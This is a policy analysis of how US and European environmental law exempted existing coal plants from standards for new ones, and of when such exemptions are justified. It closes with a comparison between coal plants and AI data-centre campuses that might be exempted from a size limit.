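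Exempt boilers emitted 2.05 lb more per hour for each megawatt of capacity. For an exempt boiler of average size and use, that is about 1,560 extra tons a year, or about 780,000 tons for 500 boilers. By this estimate, about half of the extra pollution came from dirtier operation and the rest from longer lives and longer operating hours. The split is uncertain because these 500 boilers may have differed from the average and the narrower sample showed no clear effect on emission rates.

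The estimated harm has changed far more than the estimated effect on retirement. The 2022 paper estimated the harm at $65 billion (in 2000 dollars) for 1998, falling to just over $10 billion by 2017. The published version puts it at up to $2.5 billion a year, which the researchers call conservative. The estimated effects on retirement and hours grew between the two versions, so they cannot explain the 96% drop from $65 billion to $2.5 billion. The difference must come from the estimated emissions, the value placed on each ton or the years covered. The 2022 figure implied damage of about $40,000 a ton. It valued every ton at the harm from one additional ton, a method the researchers said tends to overstate the total.

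The 2022 calculation also left out trading in sulphur dioxide allowances. If exempt boilers had closed sooner, their owners could have sold the spare allowances or saved them for later, so the exemption's effect on total national emissions after 1995 was probably smaller than the calculated 1.6 million tons.

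## What closed or cleaned up exempt plants in the United States and Europe?

About a third of American coal plants eventually came under a settlement over the modification rule. A national cap on sulphur dioxide, limits on mercury, and cheap natural gas also put pressure on old plants, whether or not their owners had modified them. The European Union gave owners who would not meet new limits a fixed number of hours to run their plants before closing them. Since 2025, however, the US government has ordered several old plants to stay open.

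### A cap on sulphur dioxide

Congress amended the Clean Air Act again in 1990 and created the Acid Rain Program. The program set a permanent national cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants and required owners to hand in a tradable allowance for each ton emitted. The cap covered the largest boilers first and later nearly all boilers above 25 MW, whatever their age. This put a price on every ton that exempt plants emitted, though they still did not need scrubbers.

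Existing plants received free allowances. As Bialek and colleagues explain, the law multiplied the heat in the fuel each plant had burned between 1985 and 1987 by an emission rate, then adjusted the results to match the total to the cap. Plants that opened later got nothing under this formula. An owner who closed an old plant kept receiving its allowances.

The free allowances were a second benefit to existing plants, but unlike the first, they did not reward owners for keeping the plants open. Suppose a plant receives 12,000 free allowances a year and emits 20,000 tons, and an allowance costs $200.

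| If the plant closes, its owner | Yearly cost of allowances while it runs | Yearly income from allowances once it closes | Gain from closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the free allowances (the actual rule) | $1.6 million, for 8,000 more | $2.4 million, from selling 12,000 | $4.0 million |
| Loses the free allowances | $1.6 million, for 8,000 more | None | $1.6 million |

Under the actual rule, closing saves the owner $4.0 million, the full price of 20,000 tons. The owner would save the same amount with no free allowances. If closing the plant ended the allocation, the owner would have to keep it open to receive free allowances worth $2.4 million a year. A cleaner plant that emitted only 5,000 tons could then earn $1.4 million a year by selling its spare 7,000 allowances, but only while it ran.

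The owner of a new plant had to buy every allowance. Each ton also cost the owner of an old plant $200, because that owner had to either buy another allowance or give up selling one, so the old plant was no cheaper to run. Bialek and colleagues therefore think the free allowances probably had no effect on how much owners ran their boilers or when they retired them.

The strength of the incentive depended on the price of an allowance, which ranged from one cent to $860 over the years studied. At those prices, a year's emissions from the plant in the example would have cost between $200 and $17.2 million.

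Owners mostly seem to have cleaned up their plants. Oren reports that the programme led some to install scrubbers and others to switch to low-sulphur coal. Power plants now emit 95% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, which calls the programme instrumental. The cap cannot explain the whole drop, since the NSR settlements, the mercury standards and the decline of coal also reduced sulphur dioxide. But it was easier to administer than the modification rule, because EPA only had to measure what came out of the chimney, not decide whether a repair was routine or predict how many hours a plant would run after it.

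### The deadline Congress rejected

The 1990 amendments left the exemption from new-plant standards in place. In October 1998, two senators introduced bills to end it, but neither passed (Varadarajan 2003, *Billboards and Big Utilities*). Patrick Leahy of Vermont's bill would have given existing generating units ten years to meet NSR requirements, along with further standards for nitrogen oxides, carbon dioxide and mercury. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut's bill would also have made exempt units meet NSR requirements.

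If Congress had enacted Leahy's bill that year, the exemption would have ended in about 2008. AEP's settlement gave it until 2018 to finish the required sulphur dioxide cuts, and owners whom the government never sued had no deadline.

Varadarajan attributes the defeat to the arguments of electricity companies and their allies in Congress, but considers lobbying alone too simple an explanation. Owners could also claim that the Constitution forbade the government to take away the value of their plants without compensation, and this argument still influenced legislators. A ten-year delay partly addresses it by giving owners time to earn back more of their investment, but the bills still failed.

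### Interstate rules and mercury standards

In 1998, EPA issued its first broad rules on pollution that drifts across state borders. It expanded them in 2005 with the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From 2009, that rule in effect required boilers in upwind states to hand in two acid rain allowances for each ton of sulphur dioxide, which doubled the cost of emitting a ton at any given allowance price. After a court sent the rule back, EPA wrote the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule in 2011 to replace it. An appeals court rejected the new rule in 2012, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2014, and the new rule replaced the old one in 2015.

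By then the rule required little further reduction in sulphur dioxide. It divided the states it covered into two groups, and Bialek and colleagues note that most states in the first group already emitted less in 2015 than the rule would allow from 2017. Allowances sold for $1 to $5, so a plant emitting 20,000 tons a year would have needed at most $100,000 worth of allowances. Some owners may have cut emissions earlier because they saw the rule coming. But an expense that small would hardly have closed a plant, so the later closures must mostly have had other causes.

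The mercury standards were harder to avoid, because owners could not comply by buying allowances. EPA issued them in 2012 under a part of the Act that covers hazardous pollutants and applies to both existing and new plants. Coal plants had previously faced no federal limit on mercury. Oren credits the standards with billions of dollars of investment in pollution controls and a halving of mercury emissions between 2004 and 2014. The standards can explain only part of that fall, because EPA issued them eight years into the period. *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants*, a press release from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that has sued over the rules, puts the eventual reduction at 90%.

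The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants. Owners still had to comply with the mercury standards while EPA reconsidered.

### Cheap gas

Coal generated 52.8% of American electricity in 1999, according to a figure Varadarajan quotes. It now generates less than 20%. Companies building new plants in the late 1990s already preferred gas turbines, which cost less to build, used fuel more efficiently and polluted far less. From about 2008, shale drilling made gas much cheaper.

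Gas also weakened new source bias, because a new gas plant doesn't need a scrubber. In the earlier invented example, an old plant's running cost started at $30 per MWh and rose by $1 a year, so its owner waited 20 years to replace it with a new coal plant at $50. If a new gas plant can replace it at $38, the owner waits eight years.

Cheap gas and regulation worked together to close coal plants, so their shares of the closures are hard to separate. Suppose an old coal plant costs $36 per MWh to run, and mercury controls would raise that to $41. Gas plants often set the market price of electricity, so cheaper gas lowers the price the coal plant receives.

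| | Expensive gas: electricity sells for $50 | Cheap gas: electricity sells for $38 |
|---|---|---|
| No mercury standard | Plant earns $14 per MWh | Plant earns $2 per MWh |
| Mercury standard | Plant earns $9 per MWh | Plant loses $3 per MWh |

This plant would survive either cheap gas or the standard alone, but closes when it faces both. Removing either one would have kept it open, so one researcher could correctly attribute the closure to gas and another to the standard. The percentages attributed to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100.

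Even so, gas was probably the more important of the two. In 1998, before gas prices fell, Biewald and colleagues estimated that holding every coal plant to the standards for new ones would close few. That estimate did not cover mercury, but it suggests that most old plants could have afforded expensive controls as long as electricity prices stayed high. In 2016, Oren called EPA's rules only "one reason" some old coal plants were closing.

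### Europe's budgets of operating hours

The European Union dealt with old plants more directly. Its Large Combustion Plant Directive of 2001 set pollution limits that large existing plants had to meet from 2008. An owner who did not want to pay for controls could instead promise in writing to run the plant for no more than 20,000 hours between the start of 2008 and the end of 2015, and then shut it down. Its successor, the Industrial Emissions Directive, tightened the limits and offered a similar option, with 17,500 hours between 2016 and 2023.

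An owner could use a plant's 20,000 hours at any time in the eight years. The plant could run about 29% of the time throughout, or run nonstop and use up its hours in less than two and a half years. Two British coal plants that accepted this limit, Kingsnorth and Didcot A, closed in December 2012 and March 2013, well before the deadline.

The hour limit matters because a closing date alone would let an owner run the plant as hard as possible until then. A 500 MW plant that emits 10 lb of sulphur dioxide per MWh would emit 140,000 tons if it ran 7,000 hours a year for eight years. A limit of 20,000 hours would cap its emissions at 50,000 tons.

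The budget also avoids most of the American dispute over repairs, because the regulator only needs to count hours. An owner may replace any part of the plant, but new boiler tubes add no hours to the budget, so there is little reason to pay for a major renovation.

A limit on operating hours still depends on the government's willingness to enforce it when electricity is short. An agreement with the state of Maryland allows the 397 MW Unit 4 at the Wagner power station to burn oil for no more than 438 hours a year, or 5% of the time. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that by August the regional grid operator, PJM, estimated that the unit had no hours left for 2026. State and federal officials told PJM that changing the limit would take a long time, so the US Department of Energy (DOE) used emergency powers to let the unit exceed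 it.

The Wagner order is fairly narrow. It lets the unit run beyond its limit only in specified circumstances, such as when PJM declares or expects a grid emergency. PJM must report each use by the next business day, and any duty to pay fees or buy allowances for the extra emissions still applies. But when a budget has no procedure for emergencies, officials may look for one elsewhere in the law, as they did here.

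### California's postponed deadlines

California set deadlines for its coastal power plants without limiting the hours they could run before then. In 2010 the state's water board adopted a policy against cooling power plants with large volumes of seawater, because drawing in the water kills fish and other marine life. Each coastal plant had to cut its intake sharply or shut down by a set date.

The deadline for the gas plants at Alamitos, Huntington Beach and Ormond Beach was the end of 2020. The board moved it to 2023 and then to 2026, each time because state energy officials feared that the grid would run short of power. In 2022 legislators also moved the deadline for Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, to 2030.

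California's experience suggests that a deadline holds only if something has replaced the plant by then. The state had ten years' notice of the first deadline, but officials judged that there was not enough replacement power and postponed it rather than risk blackouts.

### Federal orders to keep plants open

Consumers Energy was due to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that the replacement sources would be cleaner and cheaper and would more than make up for the lost output. On 23 May the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to remain available for 90 days, and it has kept renewing the order since.

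DOE relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it issue orders to power plants during a war or an emergency. It issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the following two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Many of the recent orders, like the earlier ones, are short responses to extreme weather. But DOE has also used them to keep seven plants, six of which burn coal, open past their planned closing dates.

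In *Trump’s DOE keeps forcing coal plants to stay open. Here’s the latest*, Kempe describes several owners who did not want DOE's orders to keep their plants open. CenterPoint Energy called its Culley unit in Indiana unreliable and asked DOE not to renew its order. Two co-owners of the Craig plant in Colorado said they would bear unnecessary costs. The Centralia plant in Washington state had sat idle in the months since its order. At the Schahfer plant in Indiana, one of the two units under orders did not run from July 2025 through at least March 2026, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. The plant's owner estimated that repairing and running it could cost more than $1 billion through 2027.

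Under the modification rule, owners wanted to keep old plants open because they made money, but some of the plants in these cases appear to lose money. *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping Campbell open at $259 million through June 2026, after subtracting $239 million in revenue. The Sierra Club, which opposes the orders, estimates that they have cost electricity customers in six states more than $600 million in total.

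On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that DOE may use section 202(c) only when a serious electricity shortage threatens and calls for immediate action by DOE rather than the states. DOE had pointed to a possible shortfall in the summer of 2025, but the reliability report it cited had found adequate supplies for peak demand in the region.

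The court also warned that these orders could discourage new construction. An old plant that stays open regardless of its costs adds to supply and lowers the price a new plant could earn. This resembles new source bias, although the old plant's advantage comes from a direct order instead of a weaker pollution standard.

The ruling has not closed Campbell. DOE asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 13 November it issued its seventh order for the plant, which runs to 12 February 2027. Michigan has urged the court to refuse the request (Mehta 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). An owner takes little legal risk by obeying in the meantime, because Section 202(c) protects anything a company does to comply with an order in force, even if a court later strikes the order down.

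Energy secretary Chris Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", and DOE cites the extreme cold of early 2026. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* reports that environmental groups see no evidence the grid has ever needed Campbell to avoid an emergency. Both claims are hard to prove because they depend on what would have happened without the plant. The evidence from the idle and broken plants is clearer, since a unit that could not run did not prevent a blackout.

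DOE's description of Campbell also shows how flexible a plant's expected lifetime can be. DOE (2026) says the plant was due to close 15 years before the end of its "scheduled design life", which would have been in 2040. The oldest part of the plant would then be about 78 years old, compared with the 50 years that the Congressional Budget Office considered usual in 1982.

Coal plants under the orders make up only roughly a fifth of the coal capacity that has stayed open past its planned closure. DOE says that more than 17 gigawatts (GW) of coal capacity due to close remained available in 2025, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026). POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) lists about 4.4 GW under stay-open orders in April 2026, including a 0.76 GW plant that burns gas and oil, which leaves about 3.6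 GW of coal. Owners presumably postponed most of the other closures themselves, as demand grew and the government relaxed its rules.

### Weaker limits on mercury and carbon dioxide

The Trump administration has also reduced the cost of running old coal plants. In 2025 it invited owners to request, by email, a two-year exemption from the mercury standards that EPA updated in 2024. Reuters counted 68 coal plants that received one (*US environment agency to weaken rule limiting harmful mercury, air toxics*, The Straits Times), while Earthjustice counts 71.

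In February 2026, EPA repealed the 2024 update to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards for every plant. The update had cut the limit on filterable particulate matter, which EPA uses as a proxy for toxic metals other than mercury, from 0.030 to 0.010 lb per million Btu. It had also cut the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, by 70%. National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026) explains that the 2012 limits, which EPA considers safe, apply again.

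The repeal therefore falls well short of ending mercury regulation. EPA expects it to save owners about $670 million through 2037. It also estimates that mercury emissions in 2035 will be 23% higher than under the 2024 rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Earthjustice says most plants had already met the stricter limits or were about to. If so, the repeal probably saved few plants from closing, apart from some of the dirtiest.

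Limits on carbon dioxide could have closed many more plants. The 1970 Act contained one provision for standards on existing plants, which Oren describes as a gap-filler for pollutants its other parts did not cover. States applying it could consider a plant's remaining useful life. EPA used this provision for the Clean Power Plan of 2015, which the Supreme Court suspended in 2016. EPA used it again in 2024 for a rule that would have made some coal plants capture 90% of their carbon dioxide.

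On 14 September 2026 EPA repealed most of the 2024 rule, including its requirements for existing coal plants and for those undergoing a large modification. It also proposed to repeal all remaining carbon dioxide standards for power plants. According to EPA (2026), the 2024 requirements would have caused "premature retirement of many power plants" and their repeal will save up to $310 billion. The agency has an interest in reporting large effects, but its critics agree about their direction.

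Officials have repeatedly cited data centres as a reason for these measures. EPA justified the mercury repeal partly by pointing to growing electricity demand from AI, and ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that officials want older coal plants to help meet it. In *Trump’s ‘largest deregulatory action ever’ in the power sector* (Blum, 2026), energy specialists say the main immediate effect of the carbon repeal would be to keep old coal and gas plants viable for longer, providing power for data centres. One of them, Dan Romito, described coal as a stopgap for three to five years while companies develop nuclear and geothermal plants. In 1970, Congress also expected old coal plants to be temporary.

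DOE's reasoning also depends on demand. POWER's *Federal Grid Interventions Enter a Second Phase as DOE Extends Emergency Orders* (2025) describes the study DOE cites, which found that blackouts could become 100 times more common by 2030 if plants retired as planned without enough firm replacements. It predicted a 34-fold increase even if no plants retired. On these figures, cancelling every retirement would reduce the projected risk by about two thirds but still leave it far above today's level.

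Most data centres have backup generators that could supply emergency power. In May 2026 DOE authorised PJM to call on those generators for three days.

### Power plants outside the Acid Rain Program

In July 2026 EPA narrowed the Acid Rain Program, the measure that had applied most directly to exempt plants. It issued guidance that the programme does not cover "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the public grid. EPA (2026) reasons that the law covers plants that sell electricity or must report to DOE as generating units, and that an islanded plant meets neither condition. The agency presented the guidance as a way to help companies build power plants for data centres. The only example it gave was a planned gas plant of about 500 MW that would supply an adjacent data centre.

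The guidance is not a final decision about any particular plant, and state rules may differ. Owners must still comply with NSR, the NSPS and the standards for hazardous pollutants, and a plant that later connects to the grid may come under the programme. A future administration could easily withdraw the guidance, because EPA issued it without formal rulemaking.

The exception will probably add little sulphur dioxide while islanded plants burn gas. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs*, notes that these plants also escape the programme's limits on nitrogen oxides, but those limits apply to coal plants. The exception would matter much more if an islanded plant burned coal, because its emissions would not count towards the cap, and the cap would no longer limit the total from all power plants.

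## When is exempting existing facilities justified?

There are good reasons to treat existing facilities more leniently than new ones, but most support a delay rather than a permanent exemption. These reasons concern the cost of altering a facility and the money its owner has invested in it, both of which matter less as the facility ages. The main exception is political, since legislators may be unable to pass a law unless it exempts existing companies, and those companies still value the exemption after they have recovered their investment.

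Lawmakers have options besides exempting old facilities or treating them like new ones. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) surveys the relief that American environmental laws have given to existing companies and property owners.

| Relief | Example |
|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Owners of old lawnmowers never have to meet newer emission limits |
| Exemption until a particular event | Berkeley, California, requires energy and water improvements when an owner sells a home or spends $50,000 renovating it |
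| Exemption until a fixed date | Owners of existing underground storage tanks had until December 1998 to upgrade or close them |
| Money | Federal grants covered 75% of the cost of building local sewage works between 1972 and 1981 |
| None | Companies had to pay to clean up hazardous waste even if they had dumped it legally |

Old coal plants were exempt until their owners modified them. Huber points out that this leaves the timing partly to the owner, who can try to put off the event that ends the exemption forever. A fixed date is harder to avoid, but owners lobby for a late one and legislators can move it, as Congress did when it extended the Clean Water Act's 1983 deadline to 1989. Owners can also ignore the date. Operating a substandard storage tank after the deadline for tanks could bring a fine of $11,000 a day, yet the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2001 that over a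 quarter of tanks still did not comply with the regulations.

### When new equipment costs more than the harm it prevents

A rule that is worthwhile for new facilities can be wasteful for existing ones. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) gives the example of a factory whose owner installed a scrubber five years ago, before a cheaper and more effective one came onto the market. Anyone building a factory now should install the new scrubber. But the owner of the old factory would pay the full price of a new scrubber to prevent only the pollution that the old one lets through.

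Shavell models this in two periods. In the first, an owner buys a lasting safety device without knowing how much harm an accident would do. Everyone knows this by the second period. The government wants to minimise the cost of safety plus the expected harm (the probability of an accident times the harm it would do).

Suppose an accident would do $700,000 of harm and the old device leaves a 7% chance of one. A new device costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5%. Keeping the old device means $49,000 of expected harm. Replacing it means $35,000 of expected harm plus the $20,000 price, or $55,000, so the owner should keep the old one. In general, an exemption is worthwhile when

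*C* + *T* − *S* − *M* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H*

Here *C* is the price of the new device, *T* the cost of fitting it into an existing facility, *S* the resale value of the old device and *M* the upkeep the owner saves by getting rid of it. On the right, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices, and *H* is the harm an accident would cause. Shavell's examples show how easily the answer changes.

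| Situation | Net cost of changing | Extra harm prevented | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Same, but the old device would sell for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Harm of $900,000; new device costs $22,000 and cuts the chance to 4% | $22,000 | $27,000 | No |
| Same, but fitting the device costs $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
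| Same, but a renovation reduces the fitting cost to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | No |

This argument weakens as the old device ages and its upkeep rises. In the $700,000 example, the exemption stops being worthwhile once upkeep exceeds $6,000. When the old device wears out, the owner has to buy another anyway, so the only remaining reason for an exemption is any extra cost of fitting the better one.

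The argument is also weaker if the owner never had a device, because a factory's first scrubber prevents much more pollution than a replacement does. If the owner in the $900,000 example had no device and faced a 10% chance of an accident, a new device would prevent $54,000 of harm. Fitting it would have to cost over $32,000 to justify an exemption, compared with $5,000 for an owner who already had the old device. Most old coal plants had no scrubber, so the case for exempting them depended largely on the difficulty of fitting one.

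Exempting a facility can make sense if it will close soon, as Congress thought many coal plants would. A $30 million retrofit that prevents $5 million of harm a year is worth making at a plant that will run for ten more years, but not at one that will close in four. This justification depends on the facility actually closing, which an exemption with no end date makes less likely.

Shavell's model also supports ending an exemption when an owner modifies a facility, because fitting new safety equipment costs less when a factory has already stopped production for a renovation. But a limit on renovation spending would track that saving only roughly. An owner could lose the exemption by building an expensive staff cafeteria that made it no easier to replace the furnace, or keep the exemption after a cheap upgrade that would have made replacement easy. Some owners would also hold their spending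 just below the limit. Shavell considers the exemption for power plants seriously flawed because it lasted so long and let owners substantially modify highly polluting plants without losing it.

None of this justifies an exemption from rules about day-to-day conduct, such as how often a company inspects a tank for leaks. More frequent inspections cost an old company no more than a new one. An exemption is also unnecessary if owners must pay for all the harm they cause, whether through lawsuits or a pollution tax, because they have a reason to replace equipment only when it is worth the cost.

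### How much of an investment to protect

Owners also argue that changing the rules after they have invested is unfair. Huber replies that this argument, taken to its extreme, would prevent any change in the law. It is also hard to say when reliance begins. If the law protects a company that has built a factory, it is not obvious why it should refuse to protect one that has only planned a factory. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006) adds that officials cannot easily distinguish an owner who honestly expected the rules to stay the same from one who rushed to build before they changed.

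These are good objections to freezing the law, but not to giving owners time to recover the money they have already spent. Suppose a facility costs $500 million and earns $75 million a year after running costs. Investors who require an 8% return recover their money in about ten years. Closing the facility in year 2 would leave them with a large loss, but closing it in year 15 would not. There is much less reason to protect the later profits, even if the owner had counted on them, because the investment was worth making without them.

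The appropriate period depends on the facility. At $50 million a year, the same investors would need about 21 years. An AI campus might need separate periods for its chips and buildings because they last for different lengths of time.

Cities already apply this reasoning to zoning. In many states, a city that bans a type of business from an area can let an existing one stay open for a set period and then close it without compensation, a method called amortisation. Serkin and Vandenbergh explain in *Prospective Grandfathering* (2018) that the period must be long enough for the owner to recover a sufficient part of the investment. Courts disagree about whether amortisation is lawful. A Pennsylvania court rejected it in 1991 in a case about an adult bookstore, but a Mississippi court upheld amortisation periods for billboards in 2001.

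Owners who claim in court that a regulation has unconstitutionally taken their property usually lose. Huber cites a study in which owners won 9.8% of a sample of such claims. In 2004, Oregon voters passed a measure requiring compensation when regulation reduced a property's value, then scaled it back in 2007 after a surge of development on farmland.

Nash and Revesz (2007) conclude in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that fairness does not justify exemptions that lack significant limits. This seems right, because in the example above, a forty-year exemption would protect thirty years of profits beyond what the investors needed to recover their money, while competitors who built later would have to pay for controls.

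### Whether investors need permanent rules

A related argument is that companies will not invest if the government keeps changing the rules. Shavell agrees that laws should change less often than they would if nobody had invested in complying with them. When a government cannot practically distinguish old facilities from new ones, it may do best to leave the law alone until the benefits of a change outweigh the cost of replacing equipment that still works. But he rejects the idea that a justified change in the law would discourage too much investment. Hsu thinks some discouragement may even be desirable, because it gives investors a reason to consider the harm a facility might do.

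Investors can also plan around a rule that changes on a known date. During the Clinton administration, landowners could accept limits on how they used endangered species' habitat in return for a promise of no further restrictions for a fixed term. According to Huber, some of these agreements had terms of thirty, fifty or even a hundred years.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, questions whether the government should protect investors from policy changes at all. Like Revesz and Lienke, he compares the risk of a new law to other business risks, and argues that markets generally handle such risks more efficiently than government relief does. He also notes that the government is inconsistent. It often gives relief when it reforms taxes or deregulates an industry, but none when courts gradually change liability rules.

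Companies can rarely insure against a change in the law. Insurers can cover fires because only a few customers have one in any year, whereas a new law can impose losses on a whole industry at once. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, concludes that governments should generally make legal changes milder than they would if insurance were available. This argument supports a weaker standard but not a permanent exemption. It also applies less to large public companies, whose shareholders can spread their money across many industries.

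### Building early to get the exemption

Before a law passes, companies that expect it to exempt existing facilities may build more of the kind it would restrict. Suppose a facility costs $100 million. Its future profits are worth $130 million today if the government never restricts it but only $60 million if it does, and investors think the two outcomes are equally likely. On average they expect $95 million, so they do not build. If they are sure that existing facilities will be exempt, they expect $130 million and build.

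This is compatible with the view of Kaplow's critics if one considers when each calculation applies. Shavell argues that the case against relief holds when owners pay for the harm they cause, but not when the government regulates them through standards, as it usually does. Once a facility exists, exempting it may be cheaper than changing it. But Shavell accepts that some companies would start early to obtain an exemption, which makes exemptions worthwhile less often than his basic model implies. Companies that meet a standard do not pay for the harm they still cause, so too many tend to enter a harmful business even without the prospect of an exemption.

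Companies may also delay improvements to existing facilities. *Grandfathering* (Damon, Cole and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in law, economics and political science and finds that exemptions remove the incentive to cut pollution before a rule requires it.

The problem can be worse when the government hands out rights according to past use. A fishing company that expects its future quota to depend on its past catch has a reason to catch more fish now. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, find that "Reverse-Grandfathering" would leave substantially larger stocks of natural resources than allocating rights by past use or auctioning them.

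Nash and Revesz argue that letting owners freely modernise exempt facilities after a law passes strengthens new source bias. They accept that the Bush administration's looser rules on repairs encouraged some useful modernisation, but say the rules also discouraged improvements that owners would otherwise have made.

Serkin and Vandenbergh instead propose "prospective grandfathering," in which a government announces a rule decades before it takes effect. Owners could recover their investments in the meantime. Despite the name, nobody would be exempt once the rule took effect.

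Their example is natural gas power plants. These emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same electricity, so replacing coal with gas helps at first. But keeping global warming below 2°C would require American power plants to stop emitting carbon dioxide by 2050. If a state announced strict limits thirty years ahead, a company that built a gas plant immediately would have thirty years to recover its money. A company that built in year 25 would know it had only five. Under an ordinary exemption, the second company would have a reason to rush to build before the limits took effect. State regulators could also let utilities recover the cost of gas plants from customers sooner.

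A rule like this costs little at first, which makes it easier to pass. But a later legislature can repeal or postpone it, as California postponed its deadlines for coastal power plants. It also works only for a harm that the government can foresee decades ahead and tolerate until the deadline.

### Exemptions as the price of passing a law

According to Huber, most economists and policy analysts who have studied transition relief conclude that it often undermines the purpose of a new law. Huber therefore thinks politics best explains why it is so common. Once companies expect some kind of regulation, they ask for an exemption to avoid the cost and to gain an advantage over newcomers. Environmental groups often accept the exemption because they would rather have a weak law than none.

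Stavins explains why the advantage over newcomers is so valuable. If a pollution limit makes every company in an industry produce less, prices rise and profits may increase. Higher profits would normally attract competitors, but stricter rules for new facilities help keep them out. The people who would bear the cost of those rules also have difficulty opposing them. Car owners in California defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to existing cars in the 1960s, but people who would buy new cars years later had no comparable group to represent them.

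Damon and colleagues find that favouring existing users can harm the environment, yet can sometimes be the only mechanism available. In such cases a permanent exemption may be justified, because a law that covers only new facilities can still prevent a great deal of harm compared with no law. But legislators do not always have to spare existing companies. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for example, gave shipowners time to replace single-hulled tankers but immediately increased their liability for spills.

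Unlike the arguments from cost and reliance, the political argument does not weaken as owners recover their investments. Hsu describes a new 600 MW coal plant that costs $600 million without pollution controls and $750 million with them. An exempt plant therefore has an advantage worth at least $150 million, and its owner has reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to protect the exemption. The advantage remains after the owner has paid for the plant, and it grows if the government tightens the standards for new ones. An exemption that helps pass a law can therefore make the law harder to improve later, as senators found when they tried to end the coal exemption in 1998.

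A delay may win over companies almost as well as a permanent exemption. If an owner can earn 8% a year on its money, postponing a $150 million expense is worth the following amounts today:

| Length of exemption | Value to the owner | Share of the value of a permanent exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $81 million | 54% |
| 20 years | $118 million | 79% |
| 30 years | $135 million | 90% |
| Permanent | $150 million | 100% |

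A twenty-year exemption is worth nearly four fifths as much to the owner as a permanent one, and the public gets a cleaner or closed facility at the end. Writing the end date into the original law also avoids a second political fight with the exempt companies.

Legislators can offer the owners of existing facilities money instead of an exemption. In Grist, an environmental news site, Stavins recommends the same requirements for old and new power plants, with a limit on total pollution and permits that owners can trade. He argues that owners would then have the right incentives about when to close old plants, regardless of how the government first distributed the permits. The free sulphur dioxide allowances of 1990 gave existing companies this kind of financial help.

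The political argument therefore justifies a permanent exemption only if the resulting law is better than no law and legislators could not pass it with a deadline or compensation instead. The second condition is hard to judge, because companies have an incentive to insist on a permanent exemption even if they would accept a twenty-year one.

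## How far does an AI campus resemble a coal plant?

An AI campus resembles a coal plant in that its site, buildings and power supply can stay in use for decades. But owners replace the chips, which make up most of the cost of a campus, every few years. An exemption for the installed chips alone might therefore end much sooner than the coal exemption did. If the exemption covered the site, it could last as long as the one for coal, and new chips could give the campus far more computing power in the meantime.

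Owners kept exempt coal plants running for decades, partly because a replacement would have needed expensive pollution controls. A difference between AI campuses and coal plants strengthens this precedent if it gives owners more reason to keep an exempt facility or makes keeping one more harmful. No government appears to have exempted a campus from a size limit, so the conclusions about AI below are inferences, and the worked examples combine published estimates with invented numbers.

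### Chips last for years and sites for decades

Developers train frontier models on a leading AI chip for only a few years after its release. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. The median covers only five chip designs, with times ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. An owner who installed a chip a year after its release would typically get about three years of frontier training from it.

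A chip that is no longer used for training can do other work, such as answering users' questions. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of a 100 MW data centre whose owner uses new chips for training, later switches them to running finished models, and replaces them every four years. The report acknowledges that the four-year figure is controversial. Depreciation periods in company accounts would not settle how long chips stay in use, because an owner can keep running a chip after writing off its full cost.

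Four years is less than a tenth of the 50 years that Wisconsin Electric considered normal for its coal units. This weakens the precedent for an exemption that covers only installed chips, but less than it might seem. Owners now replace chips after a few years because they can put better ones in the same place. If the law barred such replacements above the cap, owners would have to keep their old chips or go without.

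Old chips could remain profitable for a long time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site would initially earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. Running at full power all year, it would use 876,000 MWh, which would cost about $70 million at $80 per MWh. If the rental value of its chips fell by 90%, the site would still earn $240 million a year, more than three times its electricity bill. The owner would also have to pay for staff and maintenance, and would lose capacity as chips failed. Even so, many owners would probably run exempt chips for well over four years, for the same reason that utilities kept their old boilers.

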